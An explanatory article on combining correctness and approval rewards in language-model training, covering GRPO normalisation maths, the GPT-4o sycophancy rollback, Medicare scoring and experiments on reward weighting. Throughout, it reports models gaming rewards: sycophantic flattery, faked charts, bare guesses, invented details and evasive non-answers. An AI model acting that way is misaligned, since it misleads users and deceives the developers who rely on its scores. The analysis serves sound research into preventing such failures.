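- Outcome reward models, which are trained networks rather than verifiers, give steady scores and train efficiently, but a policy can exploit them through superficial patterns.
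- Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

*GLM-5* calls correctness a prerequisite for everything else, because a polished reply with a factual error can mislead the user. Z.ai gives no formula or weights and does not say whether one response receives all three scores, so this could equally describe a gate, where the other scores count only if the response is correct, or a weighted sum.

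### Training separate models and merging them

DeepSeek-AI has since abandoned the mixed stage that made DeepSeek-R1 influential. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trains a separate specialist for each domain, with rewards suited to that domain, and then trains one model to imitate more than ten of them. The imitation method is called on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response, a specialist supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next word or word fragment, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The quantity to minimise is

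$$\sum_i w_i \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_i\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. DeepSeek-AI's reason for the change is that mixed reinforcement learning often makes performance worse. The choice of weights remains, but the weights now apply to models instead of rewards.

DeepSeek-AI also stopped using preference models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it now uses a generative reward model that scores replies against a written rubric. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek-AI argues that the model's reasoning ability makes the scores robust and reduces the need for human annotation. But a policy that grades its own kind of writing could miss its own faults, so if it favors flattery, its grades may not correct that.

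*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports the proportions used in a merger of this kind. After 120 steps of the joint training, NVIDIA made copies of the larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, and trained each as a specialist teacher. One was an "alignment teacher", trained mainly on human-feedback rewards to be good at chat. It learned from a generative reward model that compared its replies with those of a fixed outside model and averaged the scores on several criteria. NVIDIA also included some training on when to decline to answer. In the first round of distillation, the alignment teacher supplied the target for 20 percent of prompts, the reasoning teacher for 25 percent, and the teacher for agentic tasks, which involve acting through tools, for 35 percent. In the second round, NVIDIA raised the alignment share to 30 percent because chat quality had improved more slowly. It also replaced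 the reasoning and agentic teachers with a frozen copy of the model to preserve those skills, because some benchmarks had peaked within a few steps and then declined.

The finished model scored 53 on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, compared with 34 for the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 71 to Ultra's 83. These scores would be consistent with a trade-off in which improving approval had reduced checkable performance, but the new model also did better than Ultra on several maths and science tests, and the two models differ in size and data as well as in how NVIDIA combined the rewards.

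Z.ai uses distillation to restore abilities that the model gradually lost while training on one objective after another. In the last stage of *GLM-5*'s training, the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints.

The final distillation stage uses neither reward, so a preference model's score cannot offset a wrong answer there. But distillation does not remove what the teachers have already learned. If an alignment teacher agrees with users too readily, the student will copy that habit on the prompts assigned to that teacher, and perhaps on others.

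### Adding both scores on one response

The most direct published test of a weighted sum is also one of the oldest. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's open recipe for post-training, helped to establish verifiable rewards as a standard stage. The institute had already trained its model on preferences, so its order was the reverse of DeepSeek-AI's. It then gave the model 10 points for each correct answer and none for a wrong one. (It picked the number 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further.)

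On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers also tried adding a preference model's score to the verifiable reward. They compared this with the verifiable reward alone at six strengths of the KL penalty. The verifiable reward alone did better, and the added score seemed to introduce noise, especially in the average across all their benchmarks. They give their advice in a heading, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM [the reward model]".

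This is good evidence against adding approval to a task that a verifier already covers. A school maths problem has one right answer, so a preference model adds little except errors. It is weaker evidence about tasks where both correctness and manner matter, such as explaining a diagnosis. The researchers also tested only one size of correctness reward, so a different balance between the two rewards might have worked better. They did find that the preference model made the best starting point for the value model, an auxiliary network that predicts how much reward a partly written response will receive.

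Other developers add a model's score to a verifiable reward, though the score is usually a rating of quality rather than a prediction of what people like. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites Qwen2.5-Math as an early example. It combined a right-or-wrong reward with a trained model's score for the whole solution.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. A language model judges each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average is multiplied by 5 to give a score of up to 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The paper reports combining the two scores at a ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of the judge, and describes the program as an objective anchor that limits reward hacking. If these are weights in a sum, passing the check adds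 2.5 points, about the same as raising the judge's average rating by just over half a point, so a prediction that fails the check could easily outscore one that passes.

*CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that generates teaching materials, uses a more even split for slides, weighting a vision model's rating at 0.6 and a set of layout rules at 0.4, both scored from 0 to 5. The weakness here was in the rules, and the developers went through five versions of them, each time fixing something the policy had just learned to exploit. At one point, the policy was faking charts with styled text, which the rules for charts did not cover.

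*AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a router that sends each attempt at a task to a rule, a judge with a rubric, or both. If the rule-based check fails to run, a language model evaluates the response instead. Medicare treats missing safety scores similarly, letting the remaining measure take over. This keeps training going, but if some kinds of bad response tend to crash the checker, only the language model will evaluate them.

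### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of these recipes relies on feedback from a product's users. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on such feedback to its existing mix of rewards and had to withdraw the resulting model, as it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The April update changed how the company used user feedback, how memory worked and how recent the data was, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

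The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback probably amplified the shift, since people sometimes favour agreeable replies. This explanation is plausible, because adding a new term can change which reply scores highest even if the old weights stay the same. In the primes example, with both weights at 1, the correction scored 1.4 and the warm reply 1.2. If a thumbs-up signal added 0.3 to the warm reply and nothing to the correction,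 the warm reply would score higher, at 1.5 to 1.4.

OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release for several reasons. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to make release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same information that the new reward used. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups by agreeing with users would therefore do well in both training and the trial. The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and OpenAI released the model because the user data was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

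OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some early versions and announce even subtle updates. In this account, OpenAI announced no change to the rewards or their weights, and it didn't say whether it would keep using the thumbs signal.

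OpenAI's account does not establish that approval overpowered an outcome check in this episode, because OpenAI never says what the primary signal was. It may have been a preference model, in which case one approval reward diluted another. OpenAI also did not publish the weights of the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total came from the thumbs signal. Several changes were made at once, and OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. Retraining the model with only the thumbs signal removed would show how much that signal contributed, but OpenAI reports no such run.

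## Why does a reward's stated weight differ from its real influence?

Even if OpenAI had published its reward weights, outsiders could not have told from them how much the thumbs signal mattered. A weight multiplies a reward's score, but training responds only to differences in score between responses. A reward that gives nearly every response the same score therefore has little influence even with a large weight, while one whose scores vary widely can dominate even with a small weight. Influence also depends on whether a reward tends to favour the same responses as the other rewards. A reward's effective weight is its real influence on training.

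### How training shifts an average

Write $b$ for $1/\beta$, so that a larger $b$ means a weaker KL penalty and stronger optimization. Let $g$ be anything measurable about a response, such as its length or whether it is correct. Since the exact solution reweights responses by $e^{bR}$, the average of $g$ under the trained policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\, e^{bR}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{bR}\big]}$$

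Subtracting the starting average gives an identity that Shapira and colleagues prove for any bounded $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{bR}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{bR}\big]}$$

When $b$ is small, $e^{bR}$ is close to $1 + bR$. The 1 doesn't affect the covariance and the denominator is close to 1, which leaves

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[g] \approx b\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, R)$$

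So training raises the average of $g$ if, under the starting policy, responses with higher $g$ tend to earn more reward. The covariance compares responses to the same prompt. A preference model might give its highest scores on easy prompts, where most answers are right, but this would not make the policy more accurate, because responses to easy prompts are not compared with responses to hard ones.

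Now let the reward be $R = w_v V + w_p P$, where $V$ is the outcome reward and $P$ the approval reward. Covariances add, so

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[V] \approx b\,\big[w_v \text{Var}(V) + w_p \text{Cov}(V,P)\big]$$

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[P] \approx b\,\big[w_p \text{Var}(P) + w_v \text{Cov}(V,P)\big]$$

Each reward raises its own average in proportion to its variance. It also raises the other reward's average if the two have positive covariance, and lowers it if their covariance is negative.

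### Equal weights, falling accuracy

Suppose the starting policy solves a hard maths problem 5 percent of the time. Since $V$ is 1 or 0, its variance is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. Suppose also that approval has a variance of 1 and a covariance with correctness of −0.06 (both numbers are invented). With a weight of 0.5 on each reward,

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[V] \approx b\,(0.5 \times 0.0475 - 0.5 \times 0.06) = -0.00625\,b$$

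$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[P] \approx b\,(0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.06) = 0.47\,b$$

Correctness falls even though it has half the weight. It rises only if $0.0475\,w_v > 0.06\,w_p$, so $w_v/w_p$ must exceed about 1.26.

That threshold is the gap in average approval between wrong and correct replies. For a reward of 0 or 1 with pass rate $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the average approval of correct replies minus that of wrong ones, so a covariance of −0.06 here means that correct replies score 1.26 points lower on approval. On average, a correct reply gains $w_v$ from the verifier and loses $1.26\,w_p$ from the preference model, so its total reward is higher only if $w_v/w_p$ is above 1.26. In the primes example the gap was 0.8, so the correction scored higher with equal weights and lower once the approval weight doubled.

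The pass rate doesn't affect the threshold if the approval gap stays the same, but it does affect how fast correctness changes. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475 at a 5 percent pass rate and 0.25 at 50 percent, so the same reward gap changes correctness about five times as fast on the easier problem.

The approximation works only when optimization is weak. If approval scores are normally distributed with the same spread for correct and wrong replies, the exact solution with $b = 1$ lowers the pass rate from 5 to 4.4 percent, as the approximation predicts. With $b = 10$, the exact rate is 1.4 percent, while the approximation gives an impossible negative rate. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect of strong optimization also depends on more than average scores. As $b$ grows, a few rare replies with extremely high scores can dominate the result and even reverse the direction of the change.

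Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, provide a way to put a number on effective weight. They calculate how closely each reward correlates with the advantage that GRPO assigns. For a very large group of responses, the correlation is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $R_i$ is reward $i$ after weighting, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. In the example above, approval has a correlation of 0.98 with the advantage and correctness has −0.06, despite their equal stated weights.

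Most of that imbalance comes from the rewards' different scales rather than from conflict between them. If the two rewards were unrelated, their influence would be proportional to their standard deviations, which are 1 for approval and 0.22 for correctness, so approval would still have 4.6 times the influence. *Two is better than one* (2026) identifies the same ratio in training on two signals, one of which is the model's own certainty about its answers.

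### Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a weight

In GRPO, reducing the weight on approval may have no effect on the prompts where the reduction matters most, because the algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

Take a group of eight responses in which none is correct and two earn a secondary reward, say a thumbs-up, with weight $w$. Two responses have reward $w$ and six have 0. The mean is $w/4$ and the standard deviation is $0.433w$, so each of the two gets an advantage of

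$$\frac{w - w/4}{0.433\,w} = 1.73$$

When training normalizes rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a reward's weight $w$ cancels if no other reward varies within the group. If two of eight responses earn the reward, each gets an advantage of 1.73 whether $w$ is 0.5 or 0.001, and the other six each get −0.58. Li and colleagues give the general formula for a rewarded response's advantage as $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$, where $K$ of the group's $n$ responses are rewarded.

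The weight matters again once one response is correct. If one of the other six gets an outcome reward of 1, the two liked but wrong responses have an advantage of 0.71 when $w$ is 0.5 and −0.38 when it is 0.001. Lowering the weight therefore reduces the approval reward's influence on problems the model sometimes solves, but not on problems it almost never solves. At a 5 percent pass rate, 66 percent of groups of eight contain no correct response.

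The problem arises more often with a preference model than in this example, because a preference model's scores are continuous and nearly always differ. If every answer in a group is wrong, the verifier alone would give each one an advantage of zero. Adding approval with any positive weight makes the group train the model at full strength to produce the wrong answers people like best. Some of the differences in approval scores may also be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's division makes updates noisier on prompts where rewards barely vary, with a minimum error inversely proportional to the variance.

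Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation on agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The secondary reward was a small bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached similar sizes, about 7 to 9, and all three runs collapsed. The advantages exceed 1.73 because Wang's software standardises across all the steps of all the attempts in a group, up to 200 values. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of a run without the bonus. The coefficient cancels only when the bonus supplies most of the variation in the group. If another term, such as a penalty for invalid actions, varies about as much, the coefficient still has some effect.

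Li and colleagues calculated how small a secondary weight has to be in a simplified model of training with groups of eight. In their model, a response either collects the secondary reward for certain or attempts the task and sometimes succeeds. Without the division, training settles on attempting the task whenever the ratio of the secondary weight to the primary one is below the success rate. At a 90 percent success rate, the division helps by raising this limit from 0.9 to 1. At 50 percent, the limit with the division is 0.52 or 0.29, depending on the starting policy. At 30 percent, it is 0.21 from one starting policy, while from the other even a ratio of 0.001 is too high. A real training run mixes prompts with different success rates, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

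Leaving out the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* reports five runs on a task where a model learns to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Without the division, correctness improved during training, but none of the final outputs had the right format, compared with 76 percent under ordinary GRPO. *GDPO* attributes this to instability, but the format reward's much smaller range may also have contributed.

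### Normalising each reward separately

The method in *MO-GRPO* standardises each reward within its group before adding them. *GDPO* describes the same step and also allows weights:

$$A_i = w_v\,\frac{V_i - \text{mean}(V)}{\text{std}(V)} + w_p\,\frac{P_i - \text{mean}(P)}{\text{std}(P)}$$

It then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

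Normalising each reward separately corrects the difference in scale. In the worked example, each reward would have a correlation of 0.60 with the advantage in a large group, instead of 0.98 and −0.06, and correctness would rise. It also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. If one of two responses fails on both rewards, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Separate normalisation gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

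It can also prevent a weight from cancelling if developers apply the weight after standardising. Two other proposals keep the ordinary weighted sum but change what GRPO divides it by. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that GRPO's divisor is the square root of the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances. In their example with three rewards, the variance of the largest makes up 91 percent of that sum. They replace the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on scale. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, divide by the weighted sum of the rewards' standard deviations. For the group of eight with no correct answer, the table shows the advantage each formula gives the two responses that earn the secondary reward.

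| Method | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.375 | 0.00075 |
| GDPO, before rescaling the batch | 0.87 | 0.0017 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.375 | 0.00075 |
| DVAO | 1.73 | 1.73 |

According to Jiang and colleagues, DVAO uses variance to identify the rewards with a stronger learning signal and gives them more weight. This is risky with a preference model, whose scores can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to quality.

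Rewards can still conflict after separate normalisation. If correct answers tend to get less approval, the covariance between the two rewards stays negative and the approval reward still works against correctness. One reward can also remain easier to earn than the other. *GDPO* reports a test on maths problems with one reward for accuracy and another for staying under a length limit. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit on hard problems. The effect became clear only at 0.25.

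The equal correlations also depend on very large groups. In groups of eight with a 5 percent pass rate, approval contributes to every group but correctness contributes to only about a third of them. If the two rewards are otherwise unrelated, correctness accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in advantages across the batch, rather than half.

A developer may not want every reward to have equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when one objective matters more or one reward model is less reliable. With $K$ unrelated rewards of equal influence, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, so every added reward reduces the influence of the correctness reward. In a run log, *What Broke & Why* attributes a failed attempt with five rewards to this dilution. None of the four variants in the log beat a baseline that gave secondary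 credit only for correct answers, but the comparison is weak because one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

Experiments on separate normalisation have had mixed results. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. For one model, GRPO raised readability from 0.70 to 0.86 but lowered accuracy from 0.66 to 0.62, while separate normalisation raised both, to 0.76 and 0.69. In a similar test with Chinese, a model trained with GRPO learned to score well on readability by writing in other languages. It did this in 69 percent of its outputs, compared with 6 percent under separate normalisation. Adding a penalty for writing in the wrong language cut both rates to about 1 percent, so the penalty removed most of the problem even without separate normalisation.

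Another experiment combined a preference model with a rule that rewarded replies close to a target length. Training one model with GRPO raised its approval score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalising the rewards separately stopped approval from dominating, but the scores barely changed from their starting values, ending at 5.51 for approval and 0.44 for length.

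In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a score that predicts human preference with a checklist that tests whether the image matches the request. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, but both improved when the researchers used them together and normalised each separately.

Jiang and colleagues got the worst result for GDPO when they trained a model on maths with rewards for accuracy and brevity. It averaged 13.4 percent accuracy with GDPO, against 39.0 percent with an ordinary weighted sum. Separate normalisation without GDPO's batch step scored 38.8 percent, so that step or their implementation of it probably caused the low accuracy. *GDPO*, however, reports that leaving out the batch step sometimes prevented training from converging. On programming tasks, Hu and colleagues found little difference between GDPO and GRPO for three of four model sizes, and a gain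 of 1.6 percentage points for the largest.

### Medicare's change of scale

Medicare has also changed how it puts different measures on a common scale in a programme that penalises hospitals for infections, surgical injuries and other conditions patients acquire during their stay. The quarter of hospitals with the worst scores lose 1 percent of their Medicare payments. The total score is a weighted sum of two domains, one a composite of complications from billing records and the other a set of infection rates.

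Through fiscal year 2017, CMS scored hospitals from 1 to 10 on each measure according to their decile. This put all the measures on the same scale but ignored differences within a decile. For 2018, CMS switched to z-scores. It capped extreme values at the 5th and 95th percentiles, then subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. Apart from the capping, separate normalisation does the same thing to each reward across responses.

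Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement matters*, scored the same performance data for 1,704 hospitals in 14 states under each year's rules from 2015 to 2018. Each set of rules penalised 426 hospitals. Only 46 percent of the hospitals penalised under the 2017 rules were also penalised under the 2018 rules, compared with the 25 percent expected from picking hospitals at random. The stated weights were the same in both years, 15 percent for complications and 85 percent for infections. Only 15 percent qualified for a penalty under all four sets of rules.

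The switch to z-scores was probably not the main cause. CMS also changed the complications composite for 2018, reducing the weight of accidental punctures and cuts from 38 percent to less than 1 percent and adding respiratory failure after surgery at 31 percent. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues attribute most of the turnover to such changes, though they did not test the z-scores separately. The 2016 and 2017 rules both used deciles, yet the overlap between them was even lower, at 40 percent.

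A composite with a stated weight of 15 percent could have this much effect because many hospitals had no infection data. CMS's rules put the whole weight on complications for those hospitals, which made up about 60 percent of the hospitals penalised in the study. Approval similarly has all the influence in a group of responses with no correct answer.

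## Does optimization flow to the reward that is easiest to exploit?

A reward's effective weight describes its influence at one moment in training. That influence can grow over a run, because each update changes which responses the model produces next and therefore which reward it is likely to earn. Training could end up increasing whichever reward is easiest to earn while neglecting the other. Economists described a version of this problem in human workers long before language models existed.

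### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Their model shows that the critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

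In that model a teacher divides effort between basic skills, $t_1$, and higher-order thinking, $t_2$, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The school values both but can measure only the first, so it pays a rate $\alpha$ for each unit of $t_1$. The rate that maximises their combined benefit is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of slightly more effort on each task, $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the test, and the subscripts on $C$ mark second derivatives. The most important term is $C_{12}$, which is positive when extra work on one task makes the other harder for the teacher.

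Suppose the test has no noise, so the denominator is 1, and both tasks are worth 1. If the tasks don't interact, the best rate is 1. If $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5, and if the ratio is 1, the school should pay a fixed salary with no bonus. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI training, with the developer as the employer and the policy as the worker. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, a fixed salary works only because teachers do some of both tasks without a bonus, and a policy's closest equivalent to that effort is whatever it already did before reinforcement learning. Second, developers who combine an approval reward with an outcome reward are rewarding both tasks. The theory explains why effort moves from an unrewarded task to a rewarded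 one, but it doesn't settle which of two rewarded tasks gets more effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedying this by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. DeepSeek-AI and NVIDIA do something similar when they train specialist models on different rewards and merge them afterwards.

### Why the more reliable reward wins

Li and colleagues analyse the case where both tasks earn a reward. Their model has one prompt, two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and three kinds of response. The table gives the probability of each result, where $\eta$ is the chance that a response earns both rewards and $\rho$ is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds otherwise.

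| Response | Both rewards | Correctness only | Secondary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aimed at the secondary reward | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Aimed at correctness | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

If training simply adds the two rewards, a response aimed at the secondary reward earns more on average, because it always earns something. The gap is

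$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

When $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the task is fairly easy. A response aimed at correctness is right 91 percent of the time and earns 1.01 on average. One aimed at the secondary reward is right only 10 percent of the time but earns 1.10 on average, so optimization favours it by a margin of 0.09.

The theorem covers every symmetric rule, meaning one that gives equal credit for either reward alone, less for neither, and at least as much for both. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the response aimed at the secondary reward towards 1, whatever mix of responses the policy starts with. The proof uses the fact that, in GRPO, raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage if the other rewards in the group stay fixed. Since the response aimed at the secondary reward does at least as well in matched circumstances, its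 average advantage is higher throughout training.

The decline can start late. Li and colleagues traced the average updates starting from a policy that aimed at correctness 45 percent of the time and at the secondary reward 5 percent of the time, with groups of eight and the same values of $\eta$ and $\rho$. The share aimed at correctness rose at first, but the share aimed at the secondary reward then overtook it and reached 99 percent after about 10,000 updates. If the true goal gives correctness a weight of 90 percent and the secondary quality 10 percent, the true reward rises towards 0.83 and then falls towards 0.19.

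The claim "from any starting point" also describes the very long run. With $\rho = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.8$ and a policy that rarely aims at the secondary reward, the same process takes about a million updates, and a real run could end well before then.

Several assumptions limit how far the theorem reaches:

- It follows one prompt and the average update, so it leaves out sampling noise and anything the model carries over from other prompts.
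- It needs a gap in reliability. If $\rho$ or $\eta$ equals 1, the two kinds of response earn the same, and whichever was commoner at the start wins.
- It doesn't cover methods that standardise each reward separately. With $\rho = 0.9$ and groups of eight, those methods also abandon correctness when $\eta$ is below 0.18, but above that the result depends on the starting policy.
- It has no KL penalty.

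The missing penalty may matter most. In the exact solution to a penalised objective, a reward gap of 0.09 multiplies the odds of the wrong kind of response by $e^{0.09/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. That factor is only 1.09 when $\beta$ is 1, but about 8,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to give correct and brief answers. With a coefficient of 0.01, the model still collapsed into guessing. With a coefficient of 1, it hardly learned anything, and its accuracy stayed at about 5 percent. They report no results for coefficients between these two, so a useful middle setting may exist.

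The result also differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's. In their model, paying for the measured task is safe when work on it makes the other task easier. In the model of Li and colleagues, an answer can be both short and correct, but that isn't enough to make rewarding brevity safe, because aiming for brevity doesn't help solve the problem.

### What happened when researchers trained real models

Li and colleagues trained models for 500 steps on hard maths problems and on programming problems, giving equal weight to correctness and one secondary reward. A developer might want two of the secondary rewards, which favoured maths answers under 200 tokens (words or word fragments) and programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. The other two were deliberately flawed. One rewarded any negative final answer, though the correct answer was negative in only about 5 percent of the problems. The other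 rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The scores are pass@4, the share of problems on which at least one of four attempts is right.

| Secondary reward | Before training | Correctness alone | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
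| Fast program | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Immediate exit | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

The model lost much of its accuracy in every row when the second reward was added. In the brevity run, the average answer shrank to nine tokens. One test problem was to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, which is 4. A smaller model trained on correctness alone worked it out in 205 tokens, while the version trained on both rewards wrote only that the answer was 1.

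The brevity score of 0.220 is higher than the untrained model's 0.076, but this doesn't mean the model reasoned better. Before training, its responses averaged 497 tokens with a limit of 512, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer, whereas a bare guess fits within the limit.

The guessing policy scored best on what the training measured. On single attempts, the model trained on correctness alone was right 50 percent of the time and brief 20 percent of the time, for a total of 0.70. The guesser was right 21 percent of the time and always brief, for a total of 1.21. The same researchers obtained a better policy with a gated rule. It was right 44 percent of the time and brief 71 percent of the time, but it would have earned only 1.14 under the plain sum. More thorough optimization of that sum would therefore not have produced a better model.

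Yuan and colleagues found a similar decline that seems to have a different cause. They trained a version of the same model on 10,000 maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, format and length. The length reward was generous, giving full credit up to 2,800 tokens and none at 3,000. By the end of training, the average of the three measures on held-out problems had risen from 46 to 75 out of 100, but accuracy had fallen from 56 to 38 percent.

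In this setup, a short, well-formatted answer earns a total reward of 2 if it is wrong and 3 if it is correct. Yuan and colleagues argue that training still gets stuck before the model learns to answer correctly, because format and length improve quickly, wrong answers in the right form fill most groups, and the few remaining correct answers give the model little to learn from.

Their own results support this. A variant that adjusted the weights during training ended with higher scores on all three measures, reaching 51 percent accuracy, so the fixed-weight run fell short even on the weighted total it was trained to maximize. These are single runs, so chance may account for part of the difference.

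Accuracy fell proportionally more on harder problems. It dropped from 86 to 72 percent on MATH-500, from 55 to 34 percent on problems from the AMC competitions, and from 26 to 7 percent on the harder AIME. We would expect this from the theorem, since the advantage of ignoring correctness grows as $\rho$ falls. But hard problems also need longer reasoning, so pressure to finish within the limit would reduce accuracy more on them in any case.

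### Easy to earn and easy to exploit

A reward is easy to earn if a policy that optimizes for it nearly always gets it. It is exploitable if the score can rise while the quality it is supposed to measure does not. The brevity reward is easy to earn but hardly exploitable, because an answer that passes the test really is short. The reward for negative answers is both easy to earn and exploitable. Accuracy collapsed with either reward, so a developer can't prevent this just by making sure each reward measures what it is supposed to.

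A reward can also be easy to earn even if the model rarely earns it at the start. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave a negative answer 0.5 percent of the time and a brief one 1.1 percent of the time. After training on the summed rewards, it did so almost always. The result depended on how reliably the behaviour was rewarded once the model tried it, so checking how often an untrained model uses a shortcut would give false reassurance.

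None of these secondary rewards measures human approval. An approval score has no fixed maximum that a model can reach by meeting a simple rule, and it is often higher for correct replies than for wrong ones. Whether it behaves like the brevity reward depends on how easily a model can win approval without being correct.

### Learned approval scores

Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that training on human feedback could raise approval without making answers more correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites this work as an example of models learning to win evaluators' approval instead of doing the task, in part by writing longer replies.

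The most detailed recent test is by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families against preference models, and separately measured quality with two larger reward models that the training did not use as its reward. They put both scores in standard deviations and calculated how much of the rise in approval lacked a matching rise in quality:

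$$\text{unbacked share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in approval}}$$

After 600 steps the share was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the pairing of policy and preference model. In one run it was only 0.07 at step 50, so almost all of the early gains in approval reflected better quality. After about step 370 quality stopped improving, and nearly all further gains in approval did not reflect better quality. Quality did not collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their KL penalty.

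The trained models' behavior depended on what each preference model scored highly. The researchers chose two equally accurate preference models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, which each picked the better of two replies about 80 percent of the time. They then tested the trained models with ordinary factual questions and with questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist.

| Policy | Preference model | Correct | No answer | Invents details |
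|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The first two result columns cover the ordinary questions and the last one covers the invented subjects. The Qwen preference model scored confident detail above honest uncertainty, and policies trained on it made things up almost every time. The Llama preference model scored responses higher when they seemed diligent, and policies trained on it explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Neither preference model could check facts. A developer who compared only their overall accuracy could not have predicted that one would teach policies to make things up and the other would teach them to avoid answering.

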